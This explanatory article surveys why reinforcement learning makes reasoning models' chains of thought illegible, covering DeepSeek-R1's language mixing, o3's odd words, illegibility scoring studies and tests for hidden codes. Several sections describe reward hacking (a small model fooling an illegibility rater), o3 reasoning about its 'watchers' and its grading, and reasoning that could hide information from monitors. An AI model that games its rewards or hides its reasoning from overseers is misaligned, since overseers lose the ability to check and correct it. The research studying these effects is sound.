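In 2024, training with a reward for correct answers made solutions to grade-school problems unintelligible. From January 2025, companies released reasoning models that had learned through outcome-based RL to write thousands of tokens about much harder problems. Some of their chains of thought switched languages mid-argument or dropped most of their grammar, and a few contained whole lines of English words that made no sense together.

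### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

An early and well-documented case came from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models trained from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning because it suspected that human examples might limit the model to human ways of reasoning.

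The model was prompted to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for using the tags. Nothing else about the reasoning affected the score.

DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers each question 16 times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

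A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 use the tags, each correct answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A correct answer gets 1.73 whether the model reached it in plain English or in a mixture of English and Chinese.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning became much longer, and self-correction words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Those habits are easy enough to follow, but DeepSeek also reported that the model's text was hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought.

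DeepSeek applied a weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, and every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty could slow changes in the model's writing, but it didn't tie the writing to that of the original base model.

### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek began training its second model, DeepSeek-R1, with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format, using rules to detect repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also had its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, translate mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025),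 an independent study of the model, notes that the exact composition of this training material remains unknown.

The next stage was RL with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This reward equaled the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. For an English question, a chain of thought with 900 English words and 100 Chinese words would earn a language reward of 0.9.

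GRPO can give this small reward a large effect. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct and use the tags. Without the language reward, they all score the same, so the group has no effect on training. With the language reward, the scores differ if half the answers are entirely in English and the other half are 98% in English. The mean language reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the purely English answers get A = 1 and the others get A = −1. On questions that the model always answers correctly, training then selects only for language.

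DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that used the same starter examples. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics accuracy was about the same, and coding accuracy was slightly lower. The reward measures only which language the words belong to, so a string of unrelated English words would receive the maximum reward.

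DeepSeek then used rejection sampling, the combination of selection and fine-tuning described earlier. It sampled several answers per question from the partly trained model and kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek also threw out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the company added about 200,000 examples of other tasks.

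Here DeepSeek selected for legibility, since the filter checked how the reasoning looked as well as whether the answer was right. If 30% of the correct answers contained mixed languages and the filter caught nine in ten of them, their share would fall to about 4% (3 of the 73 answers left from every 100). DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base on the text that passed the filter, so the new model could pick up the earlier one's habits only from that text. The rules were crude, though, and would have let through a muddled argument written in short English paragraphs.

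DeepSeek then ran a final round of RL, again with the language reward. It made the sampling less random in this round because more random sampling led to incoherent text. Even so, it observed that chains of thought often mixed languages, particularly when the training prompts were in several languages.

The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives scores for each stage. The science questions in the table come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level problems.

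| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | Science questions | Programming contests (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 80.4 |
| R1 after starter examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 84.5 |
| R1 after first RL | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 90.5 |
| R1 after rejection sampling | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 92.1 |
| R1, finished | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 96.3 |

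The finished R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and much better on programming, but it still scored lower on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. Those gaps don't measure how much readability reduced performance, since the training stages also changed the data and added general tasks. DeepSeek attributed the initial drop to the small number of starter examples. The drop in coding performance in the 7-billion-parameter test is a better estimate of the effect of readability, because DeepSeek changed only the language reward in that test.

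### Switching between languages

A reader who knows both English and Chinese may easily follow reasoning that mixes the two, just as bilingual people follow mixed speech in conversation.

How often a model mixes languages depends heavily on the language of the prompt. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted language switches in answers to 500 mathematics problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts, with an average of 7.22 switches per problem, and in only 0.6% of its answers to English prompts. Longer chains of thought had slightly more switches per token and used more of the language that the prompt was not in. The model sometimes changed language completely after running into difficulty or detecting a mistake.

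Guo and colleagues say that R1 may reason and even reply in English when a question is in neither English nor Chinese. The person who asked may be unable to read such a chain of thought, even if it is clear to someone who knows English.

### Odd words in o3 and shorthand in later models

OpenAI's o3 wrote mostly in English, but it sometimes used words in ways that no English speaker would recognise. Many of the published samples come from research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

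In the mildest cases, models use ordinary words in slightly unusual ways. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage in which o3 writes about "watchers", apparently meaning people who might look at its work. Readers can infer this meaning from the context. Another passage, which has no evident meaning, contains the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats "overshadow", "illusion" and "disclaim" many more times.

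*The Unintelligibility is Ours*, a post arguing that most apparent oddities in chains of thought are human shorthand, suggests that published samples might be the strangest in a thousand. A commenter replied with word counts from the research on o3, whose reasoning about GPQA-Diamond questions used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text does. The writer accepted that the odd words were very common, but still thought that the particular passages in circulation had been selected.

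The model also used words such as "craft", "vantage", "gloom" and "marinade" much more often as OpenAI trained it for capability, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research. Their use increased faster on GPQA than on tests of alignment. Their meanings shifted with context and never became fixed, so a reader couldn't simply compile a dictionary.

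A word can become more common because the subject has changed, so word counts need careful interpretation. OpenAI found that o3 came to reason more about how its work was graded and overseen during part of its capabilities training. That could make "watchers" more frequent without any change in its meaning, but it is unlikely to explain "marinade".

Some later OpenAI models kept these habits. METR, an evaluation group, published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that again include "marinade" and "illusions". Commenters on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* also quote the system card of GPT-5.3-Codex, in which Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they were more frequent when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

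The leaked reasoning of GPT-5.5 is odd in a much more familiar way, like notes someone made for their own use. Willison (2026) prints a sample about a web page's stylesheet in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. It begins "Need app.css truncated. Need maybe not need. We'll replace entire app.css", then lists components and accessibility requirements. Most subjects and articles are missing, and the second sentence is close to meaningless, but a web developer could follow the plan.

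DeepSeek's V3.2 also becomes terse within a single chain of thought. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* gave it puzzles about the order of events named after animals. It began in fairly complete sentences, but later it dropped verbs, used forms of "to be" less often, left out the spaces after commas and abbreviated the animals' names. The abbreviations saved few or no tokens. "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and a passage of 92 tokens in shorthand needed only 89 with the full words restored. This text is harder to read than ordinary prose, but much easier than o3's strings of unrelated words.

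### Scoring illegibility in 14 models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (October 2025), Arun Jose tried to measure how common illegible reasoning is and which models produce it, which quotations can't show. Jose tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond questions without the usual answer options, which makes them harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two smaller models that had learned by imitating R1's outputs.

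Jose split each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each chunk's illegibility, with 1 for plainly readable text and higher scores for less readable text. These fragments come from R1's reasoning about a single chemistry question.

| Score | Fragment |
|---|---|
| 1 | "I'm trying to figure out how many organic products are formed" |
| 3 | "perhaps people are thinking that elimination gives benzyne" |
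| 5 | "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2" |
| 7 | "elimination of HBr sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6" |
| 8 | "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" |

In the passage that scored 5, a chemist can still see that "benz Sibelius" should be "benzyne". Jose considered text that scored above 5 difficult to monitor, although even the passage that scored 8 contained some relevant words and reached an answer.

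Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible chains of thought. The text was usually very legible at the beginning and deteriorated as it went on, but the model returned to clear prose for its final answer. Jose saw this recovery as evidence that the models were not simply unable to stay coherent over a long text. Model size made little difference to legibility.

He concluded that RL was probably responsible, mainly because DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text while R1 and R1-Zero often did. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. R1's average is surprising because DeepSeek had used starter examples, a language reward and filtering to make that model readable. If the scores were right, these measures made almost no difference on these questions.

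### The rerun on another host

R1 is an open model that anyone with enough hardware can run, and researchers often pay a hosting company to run it for them. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to such companies. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and usually found its reasoning fluent throughout. Jose's worst samples looked like what the blogger called "token soup", a jumble of nearly random tokens that badly configured hosts sometimes produce.

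To test this, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, with the same 100 questions, three answers per question and the same GPT-4o grader. The main difference was the company hosting R1, which was Targon in Jose's run and Novita in the rerun. Both apparently served R1 with its weights stored at reduced precision, so reduced precision alone can't explain a difference between them.

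R1's average score was 2.30 in the rerun, compared with 4.30 in the paper, and no example scored above 5.

| Result | Jose's run (Targon) | Rerun (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Illegibility of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Illegibility of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

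The blogger calculated the Targon figures from Jose's saved data. They match the paper's average but not all of its percentages. The paper reports 29.4% of the examples at 7 or more. In both sets of figures, the severe illegibility disappeared.

The accuracy figures suggest that Targon was the host at fault. If Novita had damaged the model in a way that made its text more ordinary, the model would be unlikely to answer more questions correctly. On the questions where the Targon text was worst, 78% of the Targon answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the Novita answers. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it picks out the questions on which Targon did especially badly. The difference over all the questions doesn't have this problem.

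Hosts can fail in other ways too. When the blogger first repeated the experiment, some requests went to Microsoft's Azure, which often returned no final answer, apparently because the model reached a length limit while still reasoning. Running the experiment on DeepSeek's own service would have been the best check, but that service no longer offered R1.

Jose found the rerun convincing. He agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that some of his paper's claims lacked good evidence. He said he should have compared the hosts' accuracy before choosing one. He thought the Qwen results were less sensitive to the host but wasn't confident. He still considered some of his other findings interesting, including those on whether models use the odd text.

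Jose also saw clear final answers, which are harder to explain by bad hosting. The final answer comes after the whole chain of thought, so a fault that simply grew worse with length should have garbled it too. The blogger said bad hosting can corrupt final answers, but neither the blogger nor Jose explained why it would leave the answers mostly unaffected here.

### What graders count as illegible

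A second critic had also tried and failed to reproduce the R1 results. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes these attempts and the limits of using a language model as a grader. In a comment on Jose's post, the critic said grading models didn't agree well with each other and might be penalising Chinese text even when it made sense in context.

A grader that scores coherent Chinese as gibberish would make DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models look worse than models that reason only in English. This bias probably doesn't account for most of QwQ's score, because GPQA's questions are in English and QwQ's preview version mixed languages in only 0.6% of its answers to English mathematics prompts. Harder science questions might produce more mixing. Grader bias can't explain the difference between Targon and Novita either, because GPT-4o scored both runs with the same instructions.

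The grader could still distort the lower scores. Jose mentioned separate feedback that the grader had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. In the rerun, GPT-4o gave a 5 to a correct but repetitive explanation of chemical notation, with the comment that the notation might confuse readers who didn't know it. A chemist would probably find the explanation legible. Reasoning with an average score of 2.30 may therefore contain very little odd language, and a difference of half a point between two models may reflect length, repetition or subject matter.

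*CLORE* (2026), a paper on making reasoning shorter, averages estimates from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to reduce the influence of any one grader. Each model estimates what percentage of a response is illegible or irrelevant to the task. The instructions mention garbled multilingual text that doesn't contribute to the solution, so useful Chinese text shouldn't be counted. But the percentage also includes clear sentences that are off-topic, so it doesn't measure legibility alone. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all three models share.

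### What is left of the claim about training

The rerun removes most of the evidence that R1 writes gibberish, and it weakens Jose's comparison with DeepSeek-V3. That comparison can show the effect of RL only if the hosts run both models properly. DeepSeek also trained V3 and R1-Zero separately from the same model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and only V3 received supervised fine-tuning. Even with perfect hosting, a difference between them could therefore come from that fine-tuning as well as from RL.

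The rerun covered only R1, so the scores for R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3 remain unconfirmed. The two models that imitated R1 averaged about 3.3 in Jose's data, higher than R1 scored in the rerun. Imitating readable text is unlikely to have caused this, so hosting or grading may have affected those scores too.

DeepSeek's test doesn't depend on outside hosts. DeepSeek trained the same model with and without the language reward, so the test is good evidence that RL can increase language mixing, at least in a 7-billion-parameter model.

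In a report on a coding model, quoted by a commenter under 1a3orn's post, Meta says that gibberish usually earns lower rewards and declines early in RL, but can increase later when some gibberish attempts succeed. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (January 2026) trained small R1-derived models on mathematics. Several of its set-ups, especially those with very random sampling, produced nonsensical tokens while reaching high accuracy. Both cases suggest that whether gibberish appears depends on the details of training, since many models go through RL without producing it.

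The strongest evidence of odd vocabulary comes from o3, because researchers with access to OpenAI's records followed the same model through training. In the discussion of *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, one of them reported a comparison of versions from before and after safety training. The earlier versions had little of the extreme repetition, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", so capability training alone probably didn't produce it. But they already used words in ways that had drifted from the usual meanings.

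A sceptic in the same discussion replied that even those earlier samples were much less legible than the reasoning of any other model they had worked with, including R1-Zero. The sceptic's examples included models from Google, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and several were more capable than o3. The researcher objected that other companies may have trained their models' chains of thought to look normal, as Anthropic did with some versions of Claude. Without records from those companies, outsiders can't tell whether o3 is typical of what RL does to a model's language.

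## Why reinforcement learning produces odd text, and whether the model uses it

Odd words in a chain of thought could be damage from training, a harmless habit or a working part of the model's reasoning. In the first two cases, developers could remove the odd words with little loss of accuracy. But if the model reasons with them, forcing it to write plainly would make it worse at its task.

### Five explanations

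| Explanation | How RL would produce odd text | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable training | Badly aimed updates damage the model | Odd text depends on the training settings and doesn't help accuracy |
| Drift | Style wanders because nothing rewards ordinary style | Penalising odd text costs no accuracy |
| Leftover tokens | Useless words gain credit from the correct answers they appear in | A model retrained without them does about as well |
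| Compression | Pressure to be brief favours dense notes | Odd text takes fewer tokens than plain text and increases as the pressure does |
| Private code | New usages carry information better than English does | A model retrained without them does worse, and odd attempts succeed more often than plain ones |

RL training is plausibly unstable because it usually scores a whole response but updates the model token by token. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the whole-response objective that developers care about. This approximation is accurate only for small changes to the model, so a large update can alter the model in ways the reward doesn't support.

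Drift can happen even when training works properly. 1a3orn compares it to how language would change among people isolated on an island for four centuries, probably without becoming better suited to the island. DeepSeek's language reward slightly lowered coding accuracy, and 1a3orn interprets a drop of this kind as a sign that drift isn't the whole explanation. But an extra reward competes with the reward for correct answers, so it could lower accuracy even if the style it discourages is useless.

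Odd text might also help the model without carrying information. 1a3orn suggests that filler could separate a failed line of reasoning from the next attempt, making the model less likely to repeat the failure. In one sample, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" many times, writes that it is going insane and will step back, and then answers. If filler works this way, it should come in long blocks and be rarer in models that can break a loop by using a tool. A word could start as a leftover, survive because it breaks loops, and later come to carry information, so different explanations might fit the same model at different stages of training.

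### How training reinforces a useless word

Suppose a model has to work out the price of a $40 coat after a 15% discount. In one attempt, it writes, "15% of 40 is 6. Marinade marinade. 40 − 6 = 34." The answer is right, and "marinade" did not help produce it.

Under GRPO, every token in an attempt receives that attempt's score, which was 1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one in the earlier example of 4 right attempts in 16. Suppose that all 16 attempts begin the same way and that four of them continue with "marinade". Training raises or lowers the word's probability according to the sum of those four attempts' scores. If the word is unrelated to success, the most likely split is one right attempt and three wrong ones, which gives 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero. But if the word happens to appear in two right attempts and two wrong ones, the sum is 2.3 and the word becomes more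 common.

Bad luck can make the word less frequent by just as much, and over enough attempts these changes cancel out. This agrees with the earlier result that a reward for correctness alone doesn't favour one correct style over another at the optimum. But real training uses a limited number of attempts, and without a KL penalty nothing returns the word to its old frequency. Chance matters most on hard questions, because when only one attempt in 16 succeeds, every word in it receives that attempt's score of 3.87.

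In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of misplaced credit in real training. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in responses that had earned a positive score. In the responses they analysed, the number of tokens inside those errors ranged from 1,942 to 3,119 over the first 50 updates, and all of them received the same credit as sound reasoning.

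They then gave less credit to tokens that were surprisingly unlikely. For a token with probability p, they calculated

r = log(1/p) − H − log(1/α),

where H is the average surprise the model expected at that point and α sets how much extra surprise is allowed. If r is positive and the response was successful, they multiply the token's credit by 1 − λ(1 − e^(−r)), where λ sets the largest possible reduction. Take α = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and a token with a probability of one in a thousand. If the model was confident, with H = 0.5, the token keeps about 51% of its credit. If the model was very unsure, with H = 6, it keeps all of it, because an unlikely choice is normal there.

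Average accuracy over eight tests rose from 28.6% to 31.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 40.6% to 43.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model. So the surprising tokens in these models were, on balance, not worth full credit. But Lou and colleagues didn't measure legibility, and the errors they marked include wrong calculations as well as gibberish.

Meta used a blunter filter while training its coding model. According to *CWM* (2025), the filter discarded any attempt containing a token that was rare in general and had a probability below about one in 950,000 at that point. This stopped the late increase in gibberish described earlier. Meta used no KL penalty, so the filter had to prevent some gibberish that a penalty might have prevented.

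### Reasoning left over from earlier training

Leftover tokens may once have been useful. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argues that a model can first learn to solve a task by writing out steps, and later to solve it in the computation for a single token. The written steps then no longer improve the reward, but nothing removes them.

Biddulph's main example is a model that learned to approve or reject loan applications under a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. It followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote its reasoning first. When the researcher Andy Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that no longer asked for reasoning. The error rate rose from 0.5% to at least 18.7%. Biddulph attributes the increase to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but the test can't separate the effect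 of the format from that of the missing reasoning.

Other versions of the task give better evidence that RL reinforces whatever text accompanies success. A model that discussed income would naturally tend to decide correctly when the rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, and incorrectly when the rule was reversed. Across the rules tested, training generally made the model mention the deciding factor more often if such mentions had gone with correct answers at the start. If they had gone with wrong answers, the model generally learned to mention the factor less, so its final reasoning left out what determined the decision.

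*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding only the answer doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the written reasoning, or that a reader could reach the same answer from it.

### Cutting off the illegible part

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* includes two tests of whether QwQ uses its illegible text. In the first, Jose cut each chain of thought where chunks began to score 6 or more for illegibility, gave the model only the text before the cut, and made it answer immediately.

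Jose's post reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers, while the paper's abstract reports a 53% drop in accuracy. Both figures can describe the same result. If the 36% is an increase in percentage points, accuracy fell from about 68% to 32%, a relative drop of 53%. If both figures are relative changes, accuracy fell from about 40% to 19%. The second reading seems more likely, since R1 scored about 40% on questions from the same set. Both reconstructions are approximate, because the grader may also have marked some answers partially correct.

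Jose concluded that the illegible text is useful to the model. A commenter objected that cutting the chain of thought where it becomes illegible also removes any readable reasoning that comes later. Suppose a chain of thought sets up a problem clearly, repeats the word "marinade" several times, and then does the decisive calculation in plain English. Cutting at the first "marinade" would make the answer worse even if the word was useless. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters instead of 5,000 and got similar results. Smaller chunks preserve some readable text near the cut, but the test still discards everything after the cut.

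The cut also makes the model answer from half-finished reasoning, which it rarely had to do in training. This alone can lower accuracy. In exploratory tests for Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Roger found that just asking a Claude model to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%.

A fairer test would remove only the odd words, fine-tune a model on the cleaned reasoning until it adapted to their absence, and compare accuracy. Roger was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3% for any of Jose's models. Jose expected a larger drop for text as illegible as o3's, because even capable models struggle to tell which words in it matter. Biddulph suggested also trying dots in place of the odd words, in case the model uses them only as extra computing time. Jose had wanted to run a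 similar experiment but did not.

### Comparing many attempts at the same question

In a second test, Jose left the text unedited. He sampled 100 answers from QwQ to each question and checked whether legibility correlated with correctness. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, since the models wrote more illegible text on harder questions and also failed them more often. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, with an average of 0.061, which is close to zero.

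Jose considered it unlikely that the odd text is a private code that works better than English, because such a code should have made the illegible attempts more successful. But odd text could still have an effect without being correlated with success. Suppose plain attempts succeed 40% of the time, and the model uses odd text only in attempts that are going badly, which would otherwise succeed 20% of the time. If the odd text raised that rate to 40%, both kinds of attempt would succeed equally often, even though the odd text had helped.

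The critic who had failed to reproduce Jose's R1 scores also gave QwQ complete chains of thought and sampled several answers from each. Less legible chains led to correct answers more often, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length. This result and Jose's both depend on a model's scores for illegibility, and Jose's also depends on outside hosts having run QwQ properly.

Jose favoured a version of the leftover explanation in which the odd tokens contain no reasoning but trigger useful computation at later tokens. Biddulph replied that this stretches the word "vestigial", which implies that the tokens are useless. He thought a model might do worse without the tokens simply because it is used to having them. Retraining on text with the tokens removed could distinguish the two explanations, because a model that is only used to them could adapt to their absence, while one that needs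 them would have to find a substitute.

### Retraining on paraphrased reasoning

The nearest completed experiment used reasoning that was already readable. A private code could also be hidden in ordinary word choices, as Roger and Branwen had predicted. A commenter on 1a3orn's post pointed out that a writer can encode three bits by choosing whether to call a plan firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. 1a3orn answered that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to use them for a second code.

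Roger's experiment tested for such codes by changing the wording. He took 10,000 correct chains of thought on math problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording carried hidden information that the model needed, the second copy should have done worse. In a test with 1,500 samples on MATH, the two copies were almost equally accurate.

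Anthropic also reports two controls, one model that learned to write no reasoning and another that learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so the reasoning was necessary and extra computing time couldn't replace it. In a separate experiment on a weaker base model, randomly deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it much more, whether or not the text had been paraphrased first. Heavily damaged text is evidently hard to learn from even when it contains no hidden code, so an experiment that deletes odd words would need to leave reasonably natural sentences.

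The paraphrases also show how easily a model can pick up a useless phrase. In one example, the original reasoning gets the right value, −2, for a trigonometric function and then pauses to double-check it. The paraphraser rewrote the pause as "This is wrong", and the model trained on the paraphrases often wrote the same phrase. Its accuracy barely fell, but a reader who believed the phrase would misjudge the work.

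The result is good evidence against a hidden code in this early version of Claude, at least for mathematics. It is less informative about o3 or QwQ, whose odd words have no obvious paraphrase. Paraphrasing can also leave part of a code intact, so a small difference in accuracy could understate the code's contribution.

### Trying to produce useful odd text

Researchers have also deliberately tried to create illegible reasoning. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* trained R1-derived models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and varied three settings.

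The first was the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. At temperature T, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At a temperature of 1.5, a token that was a million times less likely than the most likely token becomes only 10,000 times less likely. With that temperature and a small bonus for randomness, several runs on grade-school problems kept or improved their accuracy while their text filled with nonsense. Without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, the text contained little or no nonsense.

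In one example, the model subtracts a $240 trade-in from the $800 price of a phone and divides the result by $80 a week. The arithmetic is readable, but fragments of code and text in several writing systems appear between the steps. In longer training on harder problems, the nonsense eventually appeared even at the normal sampling temperature, mostly in place of filler words at the start of a line.

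The model had apparently learned to ignore its own gibberish, as one would expect of leftover tokens. However, several independent runs ended up with the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". Chance alone would have produced different words in each run, so the starting model was probably already biased towards these.

The second setting was the KL term. In some runs, the researchers reversed its sign, giving the model a bonus for moving away from its starting distribution. The model often solved the problem in ordinary English and then added hundreds of repeated symbols, which earned the bonus without disturbing the solution. At a temperature of 0.3, the text often stayed normal even with the bonus, because the model rarely sampled anything unusual that training could reinforce.

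The third was a length budget, which should have produced dense notes if compression causes odd text.

| Budget | What happened |
|---|---|
| A mix of 10 and 500 tokens | Responses with the 10-token budget shrank to about 270 tokens, at 86.5% accuracy against 88.8% for the longer budget |
| 50 tokens on every problem, 30,000 problems | The model learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculation |
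| A budget that shrank during training | Responses averaged about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text stayed generally legible |

One question was how far ahead A finishes in a 200-metre race if A takes 18 seconds and B takes 7 seconds longer. With the 50-token budget, the model stated three times that the answer was 14 metres and never calculated anything. The right answer is 56 metres, because B runs 8 metres a second. Short budgets therefore made this model guess in plain English.

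A commenter on the same study saw gibberish under the opposite pressure. While training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to forecast events, the commenter noticed its reasoning getting shorter, apparently because reasoning didn't help. A penalty for straying far from 1,000 tokens made the text strange, and a target of about 1,600 made it complete gibberish, while a looser target of around 600 left it normal. The logs no longer exist, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a model forced to write more than it can use will add any text that doesn't hurt its answers.

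These results, and the abbreviations in DeepSeek V3.2 that saved no tokens, are evidence against compression as a general explanation. They don't rule it out for large models, which may be better at inventing dense notation that works.

### Paying a small model to be correct and illegible

*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes a more direct attempt. The experimenter rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for solving mathematics problems with reasoning that didn't look like mathematics or English. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated illegibility from 0 to 1, with 0 for an ordinary algebraic solution, 0.41 for a solution with most of the vowels missing and 1 for random characters. Training ran for up to 4,000 steps and about a billion tokens.

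In one run, the model fooled a weak version of the rater by writing a long illegible passage and then solving the problem normally. With a stronger rater, the model produced nearly the same useless text for every problem. In another run, the model wrote legibly but repeated its last line until it ran out of space. None of the illegible runs came close to the accuracy of even very short legible reasoning.

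The reward partly explains the failure. In the run with the stronger rater, it was

0.5 + illegibility × (1 + correctness)

for a response in the right format. A wrong answer after completely illegible reasoning earned 1.5, while a right answer after completely legible reasoning earned 0.5. The model could collect most of the maximum of 2.5 without solving anything, and then had to discover a working code by chance to get the rest. The run that stayed legible had a reward that paid nothing for wrong answers, so the model had the opposite problem and kept the reasoning that worked.

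A small model evidently has difficulty developing useful illegible reasoning, even when that reasoning earns a large reward. A commenter guessed that a model would need to be 10 to 1,000 times larger to develop it. The experimenter cautioned that better settings or more computing power might have changed the outcome.

### Whether readable reasoning is better training material

A model might learn best from reasoning that people dislike reading, even when that reasoning contains no gibberish. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. They paired the correct answers with four kinds of reasoning, and 25 people rated each kind on a five-point scale.

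| Reasoning | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Original R1 reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of it | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps generated by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Training on R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, although people rated that reasoning the hardest to follow. The program's steps were the easiest to follow but among the least helpful for training. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion paper, found that incorrect reasoning sometimes trained a model better than correct reasoning did.

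Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use one text to improve the model and another to explain its answers. But their results don't show that illegibility itself helps. R1's reasoning is long and wandering, so it gives the student models more worked steps and more tokens to compute with, while the program's version mostly extracts the relevant facts. A long text in clear English might have trained the student models just as well.

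### How much of the strangeness lies in the reader

Some chains of thought may look strange only because readers expect finished prose and get rough notes. One analysis, which traced DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations to human shorthand, cites the model's Chinese typing errors as support. The characters 到 and 道 are both pronounced "dào", so a person typing Chinese by sound can easily select the wrong one. Models don't use a keyboard, but they sometimes make the same substitution in their reasoning. They probably learned it from hastily typed text, since there would be no reason for a new code to include it.

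The counterargument is that o3's strings don't resemble anyone's notes, since someone saving effort has no reason to write "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Shorthand of human origin can also be unreadable to everyone except its author. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports invented jargon and emojis in a few long RL tasks.

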